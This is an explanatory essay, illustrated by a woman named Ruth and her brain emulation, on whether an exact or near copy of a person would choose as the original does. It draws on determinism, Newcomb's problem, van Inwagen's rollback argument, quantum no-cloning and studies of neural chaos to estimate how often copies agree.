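# Would a simulated copy of a person make the same choices as the original?

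## What is the claim that a copy will choose as the original does?

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to think and act as that brain would. Nobody has yet built one of a human being. Philosophers and decision theorists use the idea, along with older stories about twins, doubles and replicas, to ask whether two people with the same past, values, habits and intentions will make the same decisions and, if so, whether that changes what either of them has reason to do.

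Suppose that a firm Ruth distrusts has offered her a well-paid job. On Sunday evening she makes a firm decision to refuse it, because she expects the salary to look more tempting in the morning. While she sleeps, technicians scan her brain and start an emulation of it. On Monday two people wake up remembering Sunday evening. The original is Ruth in her own body and bedroom, and the copy has a simulated body and bedroom. The two bedrooms look, sound and smell alike, and nothing in either shows which is real. At nine o'clock a telephone rings in both, and a voice makes the same offer in the same words.

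Most people would expect both to refuse or both to accept. The reasoning behind that expectation runs as follows.

1. At the moment of copying, the copy's brain state matches the original's.
2. A person's memories, values and dispositions depend on her brain state. The copy therefore has the same ones as the original, and she has Sunday's resolution too.
3. From the copying until the choice, both are in the same situation and receive the same input.
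4. What a person chooses depends entirely on the state she is in and the input that reaches her.
5. So the original and the copy make the same choice.
6. So whatever happens to the resolution in one of them also happens to it in the other.

The conclusion is that Ruth's copy will choose as she does, whether or not she refuses. If she gives in at nine o'clock, the argument implies that her copy gives in as well. How a firm resolution fails is a separate question.

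### The terms of the argument

The word "emulation" comes from computer science. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, use it for a model that reproduces a system's internal causal workings at some suitable level of detail, and use "simulation" for a model that reproduces only the outward results. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, adopt the same distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on someone's diary. Such a model can imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would most likely invent a plausible answer, whereas a true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. Similarly, a model trained on Ruth's letters might well refuse the job, since her letters sound principled, but it would not contain Sunday's resolution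 unless she had written it down.

An emulation need not be an exact copy. Sandberg and Bostrom allow that noise or chaotic dynamics may make emulations behave differently from the original and from one another, as long as they stay within the range of what the original might have done under the same disturbances. An exact copy matches the original, at the moment of copying, in every part of its state that affects later behaviour. A near copy differs slightly, either in its state or in the inputs and chance events that follow. The numbered argument is about exact copies, which step 1 stipulates but no laboratory can yet make. Zanichelli and colleagues describe worm models that reproduce specific behaviours and fruit fly models that reproduce known circuit dynamics. Simulations approaching the scale of a human brain exist, but only with simplified biophysics. It is also unsettled which biological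 details a faithful emulation would have to include.

"Brain state" here means everything about a brain at a given moment that affects what it does next. "Input" means everything that reaches a mind from outside after the copying, including light, sound and anything the person learns about her own situation. If a technician told the copy and the original which one she was, step 3 would be false.

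In a footnote, Sandberg and Bostrom put these notions into symbols. Let x(t) be the state of a system at time t, I its input and O(t) its output. Then

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t)).

The function f takes a system's current state and input and gives its next state, and g gives the behaviour for each state. A second system emulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same input, produces nearly the same output and follows the same f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of its states. If it produces the same output by a different internal process, it is only a simulation.

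A system is deterministic when its present state and input allow only one next state. Step 4 assumes that people are deterministic in this sense. Determinism is easier to guarantee in software. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) describes two identical programs, each containing a mind and the virtual world around it, which start from the same conditions on deterministic computers and evolve "in exact lockstep". This example leaves open whether a living brain is deterministic, and it still has to be proved that deterministic systems with the same starting state and input stay in lockstep.

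"Disposition" and "resolution", by contrast, are terms from ordinary psychology. A disposition is a standing tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances. Many dispositions never show, as when someone who would panic in a fire never sees one. A resolution is an intention formed to withstand a later temptation to do otherwise. Ruth has resolved to refuse the job. She also has a disposition, strong or weak, to stick to her resolutions when offered money. The copy inherits both the resolution and the disposition, and an observer who knew only about the resolution could not predict what either woman would do.

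### Same choice, whether or not same person

The numbered argument does not depend on whether the copy is Ruth or somebody new with her memories, though discussions of copied brains tend to turn quickly to that question of personal identity. Its premises concern states, inputs and how the two interact, and they are true or false regardless of how many people are in the two rooms. Similarly, two chess computers running the same deterministic program from the same position will play the same move, whether we count them as one player or two.

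Matching choices may not require copying a whole mind. The commentary *notes on can you control the past* argues that rational cooperation between two parties requires only that both run the same decision algorithm, which is much smaller than the mind containing it. Two people could share that algorithm, and so make the same limited decision, even if they doodle different pictures while they wait.

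We can set consciousness aside for a similar reason. Sandberg and Bostrom define a brain emulator by its states and dynamics. They call it a "mind emulation" only if it is detailed and correct enough to produce the phenomenological effects of a mind, which roughly means that there is something it is like to be it. If the copy's states and dynamics match Ruth's, the copy gives the same answer on the telephone whether or not she experiences giving it. A reader may object that consciousness itself affects human choices in a way no computer could reproduce. That is a reason to doubt that an emulation could ever be an exact copy, since an exact copy by definition matches the original in everything that affects later behaviour, but it doesn't change what an exact copy would choose.

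Bostrom shows that identity and experience are also separate. One person might have two indistinguishable experiences at once, and two persons might share a single experience, so the number of persons does not determine the number of experiences. He argues that duplicating a conscious brain duplicates the experience, but the two brains behave the same whether or not he is right.

### Three claims that are easily run together

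Someone who accepts the numbered argument may put the result in any of these ways:

- The copy will choose the same as I do.
- My choice is evidence of what the copy chooses.
- My choice controls what the copy chooses.

The three claims can be called the sameness claim, the evidence claim and the control claim. Some can be true while others are false, even though they sound like increasingly strong versions of the same idea.

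A technician watching both bedrooms could check whether Ruth and the emulation choose alike, but whether one choice is evidence of the other depends on what the person judging it already knows. If two strangers would each accept a free banknote 99 times out of 100, independently of each other, they will do the same thing about 98 per cent of the time. Yet learning that one of them took the money gives no information about what the other did. Agreement, the probability that two parties choose alike, is very high here, while dependence, the degree to which learning one party's choice changes the probability of the other's, is zero. If the technicians had instead rigged the emulation to do the opposite of whatever Ruth does, the two would never agree, but each choice would be perfect evidence of the other. Even if the match is exact, Ruth can infer nothing from it unless she knows about the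 copying.

Control is the hardest of the three to define. Leslie (1991), in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, imagines walking across a plain in a symmetrical, deterministic universe and meeting his mirror-image double, who does whatever he does at the same instant. Leslie denies that he causes the double's movements. If he sees a snake creeping up on the double, he knows that another snake is creeping up on him, and each man runs because of his own fear. When both throw stones and two birds die, the double's stone kills the far bird.

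Nevertheless, Leslie thinks he has more than good evidence about what the double will do. By firmly deciding to throw, he can make it certain that the double throws, in the sense that if he were to throw, the double would too. He calls this "quasi-causing". Unlike ordinary causation, it runs in both directions, since the double quasi-causes Leslie's throw just as much.

The word "control" can therefore mean two things. If it means causing, the control claim is false of Ruth and her copy, because they have no contact after the scan. If it means ensuring in Leslie's sense, the claim is true of an exact copy under the conditions in the numbered argument. The remaining dispute is whether ensuring something gives a person the same reason to act as causing it would.

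Different questions about copies depend on different claims. Questions about sameness include whether an exact copy must match the original, how far a near copy departs from it, and whether a resolution carries over. Questions about evidence include what Ruth can conclude about her copy, about an emulation that somebody ran last week, or about herself next year. Questions about control include whether she should choose as if for both herself and her copy, and how she should choose when she cannot tell whether she is the original or the copy.

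### Two problems and two theories of choice

Ruth's decision about the job does not affect her copy's prospects, so the distinction between evidence and control makes no practical difference to her. Decision theorists study the distinction through two problems in which it does make a practical difference.

The prisoner's dilemma goes back to puzzles that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed in 1950. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* opens with a version in which the police hold two bank robbers in separate cells and a prosecutor invites each to confess. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both confess than if they both stay silent. Staying silent is called cooperating, and confessing is called defecting. A player does best by defecting alone, second best if both cooperate, third best if both defect, and worst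 by cooperating alone. In a twin prisoner's dilemma, the other player is one's own copy, or reasons exactly as one does. The problem assumes that each player cares only about their own payoff. Someone who valued her copy's freedom as highly as her own would face a different and easier problem.

The philosopher Robert Nozick presented Newcomb's problem, named after the physicist William Newcomb, in 1969. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes it, a person may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already forecast her choice. The opaque box contains $1,000,000 if the predictor forecast that she would take only that box, and nothing if it forecast that she would take both. She knows all this when she chooses. Such a predictor could make reliable forecasts by running a copy of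 her in advance.

With suitable payoffs the two problems have the same structure. Let cooperating mean that the other player receives a million dollars, and let defecting mean that one keeps a thousand for oneself. One player's winnings are then:

| | The other cooperates, or the forecast was one box | The other defects, or the forecast was two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, or take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
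| Defect, or take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The lower row is better by $1,000 in each column. But if the other player is a copy, or the predictor is good, nearly all actual outcomes will be in the top left or the bottom right.

Evidential decision theory is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected outcome, weighting each possible outcome by its probability given that one does the act. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time whichever way people choose, taking one box has an expected value of $990,000 and taking both has an expected value of $11,000. The same figures hold for cooperating and defecting with a copy who makes the same choice 99 per cent of the time.

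Causal decision theory is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected effects. Its defenders point out that one event can be evidence for another without causing it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a coin of unknown bias lands heads, which is evidence that the next toss will land heads too but does not cause it to. Likewise, what one does now does not affect the forecast or the isolated copy's choice. A causal theorist therefore assigns the favourable column the same probability, q, for either act. The upper row is then worth q × $1,000,000, and the lower row is worth $1,000 more, whatever q is.

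In *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem*, Horwich describes a disagreement over whether we should act only for the sake of what we might bring about, or whether it is enough that an act is highly correlated with something desirable. People on either side can accept that a copy will choose as the original does, and that each choice is evidence of the other.

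## Why would an exact copy make the same choice?

If Ruth's state and input determine what she does, she and her exact copy must react the same way at the instant they both wake. But the telephone rings only after each has lain in bed thinking about the money, so the argument must also show that they stay alike until then. A proof by induction does this by showing that they are alike at the first moment, and that whenever they are alike at one moment, they are alike at the next.

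### The proof

Divide the time after the copying into short steps. Let x(t) be the original's state at step t, y(t) the copy's state, and i(t) the input that reaches each of them. Both people follow the same two rules:

next state = F(state, input)

act = G(state, input)

F and G work like f and g in Sandberg and Bostrom's definition of an emulation, except that the act can depend directly on the latest input as well as on the state. The proof has four lines.

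1. At step 0 the two states are equal, because the copy is exact: x(0) = y(0).
2. Suppose that the states are equal at some step t. The inputs are equal too, so x(t+1) = F(x(t), i(t)) = F(y(t), i(t)) = y(t+1).
3. The states are therefore equal at step 1, hence at step 2, and so on for every later step.
4. At each step G has the same state and the same input to work on in both people, so it gives the same act.

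For an emulation, a brain state and a computer state are "equal" if the relabelling that Sandberg and Bostrom's definition allows turns the first into the second. The proof still works if equal states always lead to equal next states and produce the same act.

Conversation adds a complication, since what the caller says to Ruth depends on what she has just said to him. We can treat Ruth, her room and the caller as one system, and the copy, her simulated room and her caller as another. If the two systems start alike, follow the same deterministic rules and receive nothing from outside, the same proof shows that they stay alike. Bostrom's two identical programs, each containing a mind and the world around it, meet these conditions.

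The proof applies to slips of the tongue and idle daydreams as well as considered decisions, and it holds for any length of time. It does not require the whole universe to be deterministic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* describes determinism, to a first approximation, as the thesis that the laws of nature are deterministic rather than probabilistic and that they cover everything. A digital computer can run a deterministic program even if that thesis is false.

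### What happens when a condition fails

The proof applies when both people start in the same state, receive the same inputs, and follow the same deterministic rules, F and G.

If the starting states differ, the first line of the proof is false. Perhaps the scanner missed some connections between neurons, so Sunday's resolution is weaker in the copy. The proof doesn't establish whether the difference would fade, persist without affecting anything, or grow until the two women give different answers.

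The second line fails once the inputs differ, for example when a technician tells only one of the women whether she is the original or the copy.

If F or G is not deterministic, the same state and input can lead to more than one result. The copy and the original may then choose differently, but if the same probabilities apply to both, the copy is as likely as the original to make any given choice. A copy can still match the original if its software uses random numbers, because most programs calculate them from a stored starting value. An exact copy includes that value and produces the same series. Copies that take their random numbers from radioactive decay would receive different ones.

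The three conditions guarantee that the copy makes the same choice, but it can also do so when they fail. If a woman would refuse the job in any mood and under any lighting, even a rather poor copy of her will refuse it too.

Two copies of a deterministic program in identical surroundings make the same choice even when they are trying to differ. In one thought experiment, the authorities copy a deterministic AI program and place the two instances far apart in identical simulated rooms, each with a whiteboard and markers. They offer each instance ten million dollars if the two boards end up with different words on them. Neither can earn the money. If one writes "up" on a whim, the other has the same whim. A long, devious chain of reasoning leads both to the same word, and scribbling with closed eyes produces the same result in both rooms. Flipping a simulated coin doesn't help either, because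 the coin is part of the identical surroundings and lands the same way in both.

A small difference in input would be enough to let the two instances write different words. If one saw that it was wearing a blue hat and the other saw a red one, the plan "blue writes up, red writes down" would work. Without such a difference, each instance can write any word it chooses, but the two words will always match. Some decision theorists make the further claim that such a program should cooperate with its copy in a twin prisoner's dilemma.

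### If the same moment could turn out differently

Human brains may not satisfy the third condition. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, considers physical indeterminism about as settled as evolution. His evidence comes from experiments on entangled particles, whose measurement results are correlated even when they are far apart. In one game, two players who cannot communicate win at most 75 per cent of the time using ordinary shared information, but about 85 per cent using entangled particles. Aaronson argues that, unless the particles communicate faster than light, nothing can have fixed the results of all possible measurements in advance. *Reframing the Free Will Debate* (2025) also argues that determinism is false. This matters for Ruth only if such microscopic chance affects her decisions, and physics alone does not settle whether it does.

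In 2000 the philosopher Peter van Inwagen published an argument now known as the rollback argument. He imagines a woman called Alice who is deciding whether to lie, when her state and the laws of nature do not determine which she will do. She lies. God then returns the universe to the moment before her choice and lets it run again, many times. Alice lies in some replays and tells the truth in others. *Van Inwagen’s Libertarianism* quotes his figures, which include the first run. After a hundred replays she has told the truth 53 times and lied 48 times, and after a thousand the totals are 493 and 508. He thinks an observer would become convinced that the next result is a matter of chance.

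According to notes from the University of Notre Dame, the rest of van Inwagen's argument is that if it is random whether Alice lies on replay 5087, it was also random whether she lied on the first run, because the first run does not depend on God's later decision to repeat it. Her actual lie was therefore random, and so not free. Van Inwagen is arguing against the libertarian view that people have free will and that determinism would rule it out. If he is right, indeterminism rules it out too.

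Buchak, in *Free Acts and Chance*, divides the argument into three premises:

- As the replays increase, the ratio of lies to truths becomes ever more likely to converge on a definite number.
- If the ratio would converge, Alice's lie had a definite objective probability before she told it.
- An act with a definite objective probability is not free.

Most critics have attacked the third premise, but Buchak attacks the first. Van Inwagen supports it with the law of large numbers, which concerns repeated independent trials that all have the same probability of success. A biased coin has such a probability, but van Inwagen cannot assume that Alice does, because that is what the argument is supposed to establish. The story allows a series in which Alice lies once, tells the truth 9 times, lies 90 times, tells the truth 900 times, and so on. After a thousand runs she has lied in about 9 per cent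 of them, after ten thousand in about 91 per cent, and the figure keeps swinging between those values. Pruss (2022), in *The replay argument against agential control*, likewise treats a proportion that settles strictly between 0 and 1 as only one of three possible results of the replays.

Buchak's reply removes van Inwagen's support for the first premise without proving the premise false. She thinks whether the premise is true is an empirical question that nobody could test, even in principle. Her reply also does not rule out arguments that do not need a convergent ratio. Shabo argues in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery* that libertarians cannot plausibly distinguish an undetermined action from an openly randomised outcome, which nobody would count as an exercise of free will.

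Replaying a choice is like giving it to an exact copy of the person, except that the replay happens later rather than in another place. If God can replay Alice's choice a thousand times and get both answers, a thousand exact copies of her in matching rooms could also give both answers. Buchak and van Inwagen disagree about whether the variation is mere chance, but both accept that an undetermined choice could vary. If each copy had an independent 30 per cent chance of lying, two copies would do the same thing 58 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). If Alice's choice has no definite probability, as Buchak allows, there may be no definite probability that two copies agree either. A large trial with her copies would then not help predict the next one.

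Indeterminism might affect only some choices. Aaronson mentions Robert Kane's speculation that people exercise freedom in relatively few actions, ones that help define who they are, and otherwise act automatically. If so, Ruth and her copy might choose the same breakfast but decide differently about the job.

### Could physics rule out an exact copy?

Aaronson also explores the possibility that the first condition can't be met because no technology could put a copy into the same starting state as a living brain. Practical obstacles would not persuade him of this, since an optimist can always imagine a better scanner. He therefore looks for an obstacle in the laws of physics and finds the No-Cloning Theorem of quantum mechanics.

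The simplest quantum system, a qubit, has a state of the form α|0⟩ + β|1⟩. The numbers α and β, called amplitudes, fix the probabilities of finding 0 or 1 when someone measures it. Suppose that a machine copies both basic states correctly, turning |0⟩ into |0⟩|0⟩ and |1⟩ into |1⟩|1⟩. Quantum systems evolve linearly, so when the machine receives the combined state its output must be

α|0⟩|0⟩ + β|1⟩|1⟩.

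Two real copies of the qubit would instead have the joint state

α²|0⟩|0⟩ + αβ|0⟩|1⟩ + αβ|1⟩|0⟩ + β²|1⟩|1⟩.

These are equal only if α or β is zero, so no machine can copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state. Measuring the qubit first does not help, because a measurement yields a single bit and the rest of the information is lost. Quantum teleportation can recreate such a state elsewhere, but it always destroys the original.

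The theorem does not by itself prevent anyone from copying Ruth, because classical information, such as the contents of a computer's memory, can still be copied. The theorem matters here only if unclonable details affect what she does. Aaronson describes how they might. A photon could strike an electron in her brain and slightly alter the paths of a few molecules near a channel in one neuron. The channel opens, the neuron fires, and others follow until she says yes instead of no.

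Aaronson thinks free will would require more than ordinary quantum randomness, because that randomness obeys exact statistical laws. If a robot took its random numbers from decaying nuclei, he argues, replacing the nuclei with a good computer simulation of them would not take away its free will. He therefore proposes "freebits", qubits whose state nobody could predict even probabilistically. Their uncertainty would go back to the initial state of the universe, with no measurable classical object in between from which an observer could work out the odds. If freebits influence human choices, no one can make an exact copy of a person. Aaronson is himself sceptical of this picture, and claims only that it is sensible and that future findings could refute it.

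Aaronson's own essay contains much of the case against the proposal. He accepts that there is overwhelming evidence that the brain computes and stores information classically at the scale neuroscientists mostly study. If so, a scan could probably capture Ruth's memories and her resolution without capturing any delicate quantum state. He also reports that the neuroscientist Haim Sompolinsky, who reviewed the brain's sensitivity to microscopic fluctuations, doubts that they play any role in thinking. Sompolinsky says, however, that an indeterministic brain cannot be ruled out on current knowledge.

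It is also unclear where freebits would come from. Most of the light that reaches us comes from the sun, and an observer could measure the sun instead. Radiation left over from the early universe looks more promising, but it was emitted some 380,000 years after the Big Bang, by hot gas that may already have been measurable in the relevant way. If that radiation were the source, a person deep in a mine would also apparently lose her freedom while she was there.

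The speed of amplification matters too. Nobody knows whether a microscopic change takes seconds, hours or days to alter a brain's large-scale activity. If it takes days, the differences that copying could not eliminate on Sunday night would not have affected either answer by nine o'clock on Monday.

Critics may also ask why brains should be special when the weather is chaotic too. Aaronson answers that one butterfly would hardly change the probability of a storm, whereas one extra signal can push a neuron over its firing threshold. That is plausible for a single neuron, but it does not show that decisions often depend on such events. Another awkward case he considers is an AI program that reasons deterministically but breaks ties by consulting the movements of a gerbil in a box. Even if the gerbil could not be cloned, the program could be, and two copies with different gerbils would still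 agree whenever their reasons clearly favoured one option. An unclonable part of Ruth's brain might likewise matter only when she was close to undecided.

The proposal is possible, but so far no direct evidence supports it. Even if it were true, it would only rule out an exact copy of a living brain. A near copy might still refuse the job whenever Ruth did, and an emulation already running on a digital computer could still be copied exactly. Two exact copies of that emulation can satisfy all three conditions, even if neither is faithful to the person whose brain the technicians scanned.

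### Can both options be open if the copy must match?

Ruth may feel that something about her position is incoherent. To decide about the job, she has to regard both accepting and refusing as open to her. Van Inwagen argues, according to notes from the University of Notre Dame, that nobody can try to decide between two acts without believing that both are possible for them. But if Ruth is certain that the copy will match her because the three conditions hold, she is committed to thinking that her state on Sunday night and the input since then allow only one of the two.

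The problem would arise even without a copy, because in a deterministic world Ruth's past allows only one answer. The University of Notre Dame's *Free will, determinism* (2009) raises the general question of whether two options can both be open to a person when the laws of nature and the prior state of the universe are consistent with only one. Compatibilists, who believe that free will and determinism can coexist, say they can, while incompatibilists disagree.

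In *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, Drescher (2009) describes people as machines that make choices and argues that choices can occur in a deterministic universe. In his book *Good and Real*, he calls choice a mechanical process compatible with determinism. On this compatibilist view, Ruth chooses by considering the two answers, comparing them and acting on the result. She can accept in the sense that she would accept if the comparison favoured it, and no threat or locked door prevents her. Her thinking is part of F, so F does not make it redundant. The same applies to the program at the whiteboard, which writes whatever word its own process of choosing selects.

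Van Inwagen's main objection to compatibilism is his consequence argument. In the passage that the University of Notre Dame reproduces, he imagines a complete description of how things were 10 million years ago. Nobody now has any choice about whether that description was true. If determinism is true, nobody has any choice about whether such a past leads to his working on his book today, so it seems to follow that he has no choice about working on it. Ruth could argue in the same way that she cannot give a different answer, because she cannot change the state she was in at Sunday's scan or the laws that lead from that state to her answer.

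Some compatibilists think we have some influence over the past. According to *Strong Determinism* (2022), Barry Loewer holds that we can influence the past, though only at the microscopic level, but not the laws. Hausmann (2018), in *Some Free Thinking about ‘Thinking about Free Will’*, also suspects that van Inwagen's mistake lies in his assumption about the past. Aaronson considers a related view, on which present choices might help to select among microscopically different pasts but cannot affect macroscopic facts, such as whether a dinosaur kicked a particular stone. His version would be of little use to Ruth, because once a scanner has stored her entire state in a computer's memory, that state is a macroscopic record.

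Aaronson thinks the existence of a copy does make a difference. He accepts free will in a universe governed by impersonal laws, but not if a machine actually exists that predicts all of a person's choices, and he sees no operational difference between a perfect predictor of someone and a second copy of her. A more committed compatibilist can reply that the copy puts no pressure on Ruth. If her choice is her own when nobody has copied her, it is hard to see how an isolated computer could change that.

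Incompatibilists who believe in free will can hold that both options are open by rejecting determinism. Freedom in the sense of real possibilities then "comes for free", as *Reframing the Free Will Debate* puts it. But they must give up the guarantee that a copy will make the same choice. If Ruth could either refuse or accept, with her state and input exactly as they are, so could her copy. Unless something else links them, one may refuse while the other accepts. So only the compatibilist meaning of "open" lets someone consistently regard both options as open and be sure of a match.

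Ruth still has something to decide, even if she and her copy must act alike. She can know that her state matched her copy's on Sunday night without knowing what the state was or what it leads to. This is also the reply to critics who say that choice has no place here, because a description detailed enough to show that two people must act alike is about atoms and laws of motion, and atoms do not choose. Ruth does not have that description of herself.

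Ruth also cannot work out which answer she will give just from knowing that the two answers will match. The proof rules out only the cases in which the women differ, so both may refuse or both may accept. If Ruth thinks she will refuse with probability p, she should think both will refuse with probability p and both will accept with probability 1 − p, and the proof allows any value of p from 0 to 1. To find out more, she would have to work through F and G from Sunday's state onwards, which is roughly what her brain does as she thinks the offer over. If she stopped thinking because the copy's answer was already settled, the copy would stop too, and each would give whatever answer Ruth gives without thinking it through.

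## How alike would the choices be if the copy or its surroundings differ slightly?

The proof covers only exact copies that receive the same inputs. A real scan would probably get some details wrong, and a lorry might pass the real bedroom at six in the morning but not the simulated one. How often the original and the copy would still agree depends on how much a small difference between their brains grows or shrinks in the hours before the call, and on how much such differences affect a decision about a job.

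### How small differences grow

In some physical systems small differences die away. If two people let go of marbles at slightly different points on the side of a bowl, both marbles come to rest at the bottom. In other systems small differences grow, and they grow in proportion to their size, as a debt does at compound interest. If d(0) is the difference between two such systems at the start, the difference after a time t is roughly

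d(t) = d(0) · exp(λt).

Here exp(λt) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power λt. The constant λ, called the Lyapunov exponent, measures how fast the gap widens or shrinks. If λ is negative, the gap shrinks, as with the marbles. If λ is positive, the gap doubles every 0.693/λ units of time, and physicists call the system chaotic.

The equation is bad news for anyone who hopes to solve the problem with a better scanner. The time it takes for the difference to reach some noticeable size D is

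t = (1/λ) · ln(D/d(0)),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Because of the logarithm, multiplying the accuracy of the scan only adds a fixed amount of time. If differences grew by a factor of e every 20 milliseconds, to take an invented figure, a scan a thousand times more accurate would delay the divergence by about 140 milliseconds, and a scan a million times more accurate by about 280. Neither would keep two brains together from midnight until nine o'clock. The equation holds only while the difference is small, however. The gap levels off once the two brains are as unlike as one brain is at two unrelated moments.

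In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, London, Roth and colleagues (2010) investigated in living rats whether brains behave like this. Neurons signal to each other by firing brief electrical pulses called spikes, and the team recorded the voltage inside individual neurons in the barrel cortex, which processes touch from the whiskers. They found that one extra spike in one neuron produces about 28 additional spikes in the neurons it connects to. When they recorded inside and outside cells at the same time, they found that a single spike detectably raised the firing rate of the local network. The number of extra spikes does not keep multiplying by 28, because the cortex also contains inhibitory neurons, whose spikes make their targets less likely to fire.

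London and colleagues then calculated that this amplification should make a neuron's voltage fluctuate randomly by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts. These fluctuations are unrelated to any stimulus and carry no information. A brain with that much noise could still compute reliably if it relied on large, fast events that stand out from the noise, but the recordings contained very few of these. The team concluded that cortex probably uses mainly a rate code, which represents information by the number of spikes over a stretch of time rather than by their exact timing.

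In *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* (2019), Nolte, Reimann and colleagues tested how quickly identical copies of a simulated brain circuit diverge. Their model represents a small block of rat cortex, with 31,346 neurons and about 36 million synapses, the junctions through which neurons pass signals. In the model, as in a real brain, a spike that arrives at a synapse may or may not release any transmitter. The team saved the model's complete state partway through a run, then restarted it twice from that state with different random numbers, so the two runs began as exact copies. Within 20 milliseconds, the typical difference in a neuron's voltage between the two runs had passed half the value found in unrelated runs. A slight resemblance lasted for about 400 milliseconds.

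Random numbers were only part of the cause. Nolte and colleagues fixed them, which made the model deterministic, and then added a single spike to one neuron. The activity still diverged, though more slowly. Even a tiny pulse of current, which shifted most spikes by less than 0.05 milliseconds, eventually had a similar effect. They then disconnected the neurons and played back to each one the spikes it had received in an earlier run. An extra spike now caused only a small disturbance that soon faded. The amplification therefore came from the network, in which each disturbed neuron disturbs others.

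*Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* describes a larger simulation, built partly from human data, of all 34 areas of one hemisphere. Forcing one neuron to spike soon altered the firing in every area. The simulation reduces each area to a patch of one square millimetre and includes only two kinds of neuron, so its timings may not match those of a real brain. Still, if living human cortex behaves at all like these models, Ruth's brain and her copy's will differ in their detailed patterns of spikes long before either woman opens her eyes.

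### Why the choices can match even when the spikes do not

A chaotic brain can still do the same thing in the same way many times. In *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015) recorded from neurons in the barrel cortex of mice as the mice moved their whiskers to touch objects. More than 70 per cent of the spikes came in millisecond-scale windows after a touch. Responses to touch varied less than a purely random process would, and often as little as theoretically possible.

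Left to itself, the model of Nolte and colleagues diverged almost at once. But weak input of the kind that cortex receives from the thalamus, a relay for the senses, briefly overcame the network's chaos and produced spikes that were reliable to the millisecond. *Structured chaos shapes spike-response noise entropy in balanced neural networks* also notes that chaotic networks respond to a changing signal with less variable spiking than one might expect. Identical inputs, such as the caller's voice reaching both brains at once, may therefore partly suppress existing differences between Ruth and her copy, as well as avoid adding new ones. The evidence for this concerns touch and other sensory signals, though, and a decision about a job involves much more than hearing the offer.

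The other reason choices can match is that many different brain states lead to the same choice. Ruth's brain can be in an immense number of states, but her answer is either yes or no, so two brains can grow very different and still give the same answer. Similarly, two runs of a weather model that start from slightly different conditions will differ on whether it rains in London on a particular day next winter, but both will show January colder than July.

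Averaging also reduces noise. If an answer depends on the average firing rate of N neurons, each with independent noise, the noise in the average is smaller than in a single neuron by a factor of √N. For 10,000 neurons, it is a hundred times smaller. But real neurons share many inputs, so some of their noise is common to all of them and does not cancel. If neurons carry information in their firing rates, most of the voltage divergence that Nolte and colleagues measured would make little difference. They found that the number of spikes in most of their neurons varied much less from run to run than it would if the neurons fired at random.

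Single spikes may sometimes matter to behaviour. *Single spikes drive sequential propagation and routing of activity* lists experiments in which one spike set off a reliable sequence of spikes in human or turtle cortex, and others in which stimulating a single cell in a rat or mouse affected the state of the brain or even the animal's behaviour. Because the sequences are reliable, both women will have the same sequence if both have the spike that triggers it, but if noise produces that spike in only one of them, the whole sequence will happen only in her.

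For a decision that takes hours, the differences most likely to matter are differences in thought. At seven o'clock one of the women might remember that her brother needs a loan, while the other wonders whether there is any bread. A few stray neural spikes may have been enough to decide which woman had which thought, but the first now has a reason to weigh that the other does not. If the telephone rang the moment they woke, there would be little time for such differences to arise. By nine o'clock there would be many, and a copy made a year earlier would have had a year to accumulate them.

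### How often two noisy copies agree

All these accidents can go into a single number. Let q be the probability that a woman who starts from Ruth's state on Sunday night chooses A, say refusing the job. If chance works on the original and the copy independently, the sum that gave the figure for two copies of Alice gives, for any q, an agreement of

q² + (1 − q)².

| Probability of choosing A (q) | Both choose A | Both choose the alternative | Agreement |
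|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.58 |
| 0.99 | 0.9801 | 0.0001 | 0.98 |

When Ruth is completely undecided, her copy's answer matches hers only half the time. A moderate leaning raises agreement only slightly, and agreement becomes dependable only when the choice is firm. The probability of disagreement is 2q(1 − q), where q is the probability of choosing one of the two options. This is greatest when q is 0.5, so agreement never falls below one half.

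The firmness of a choice is relative to the amount of noise. In a simplified picture of how people decide, Ruth's brain adds up the considerations on each side and arrives at a lead for refusing, which random fluctuations then raise or lower. If the fluctuations follow a bell curve, a lead of about half their standard deviation makes q equal to 0.7, and a lead of 2.3 standard deviations makes it 0.99. A person can therefore become more predictable to her copy by having stronger reasons or a less noisy brain. This picture explains why the same physical noise could lead the two women to different choices about the job but have no effect on whether they walk out of a window.

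Independence is an assumption, and it often fails in a helpful direction. Some of the chance events that sway Ruth will also sway her copy, such as the caller stumbling over the salary in both rooms. If a shared event settles both answers in the same way with probability s, and independent noise settles them otherwise, agreement rises to

s + (1 − s) × (q² + (1 − q)²),

provided that q is the same in both kinds of case. With q at 0.7 and s at one half, the women agree 79 per cent of the time instead of 58. When every chance event is shared, as when two copies of a program draw the same series of random numbers, s is 1 and they always agree.

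The formula also works for choices with more than two options. The chance of agreement is the sum of the squared probabilities of each option. If Ruth could accept, refuse or ask for a week to think, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, she and her copy would agree 66 per cent of the time. Extra options tend to lower agreement because they give two people more ways to differ.

Even if the two women are very likely to agree on any one choice, they may not agree on every choice over a whole life. With q at 0.99, the chance that they agree on one choice is 0.9802, so the chance that they agree on all of fifty separate choices is 0.9802^50, or about 37 per cent. Once they have differed over something important, such as whether to take the job, their circumstances are no longer the same, and they may not even have the same options later.

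None of these figures shows how much one woman's choice reveals about the other's, which is a matter of dependence and not of agreement.

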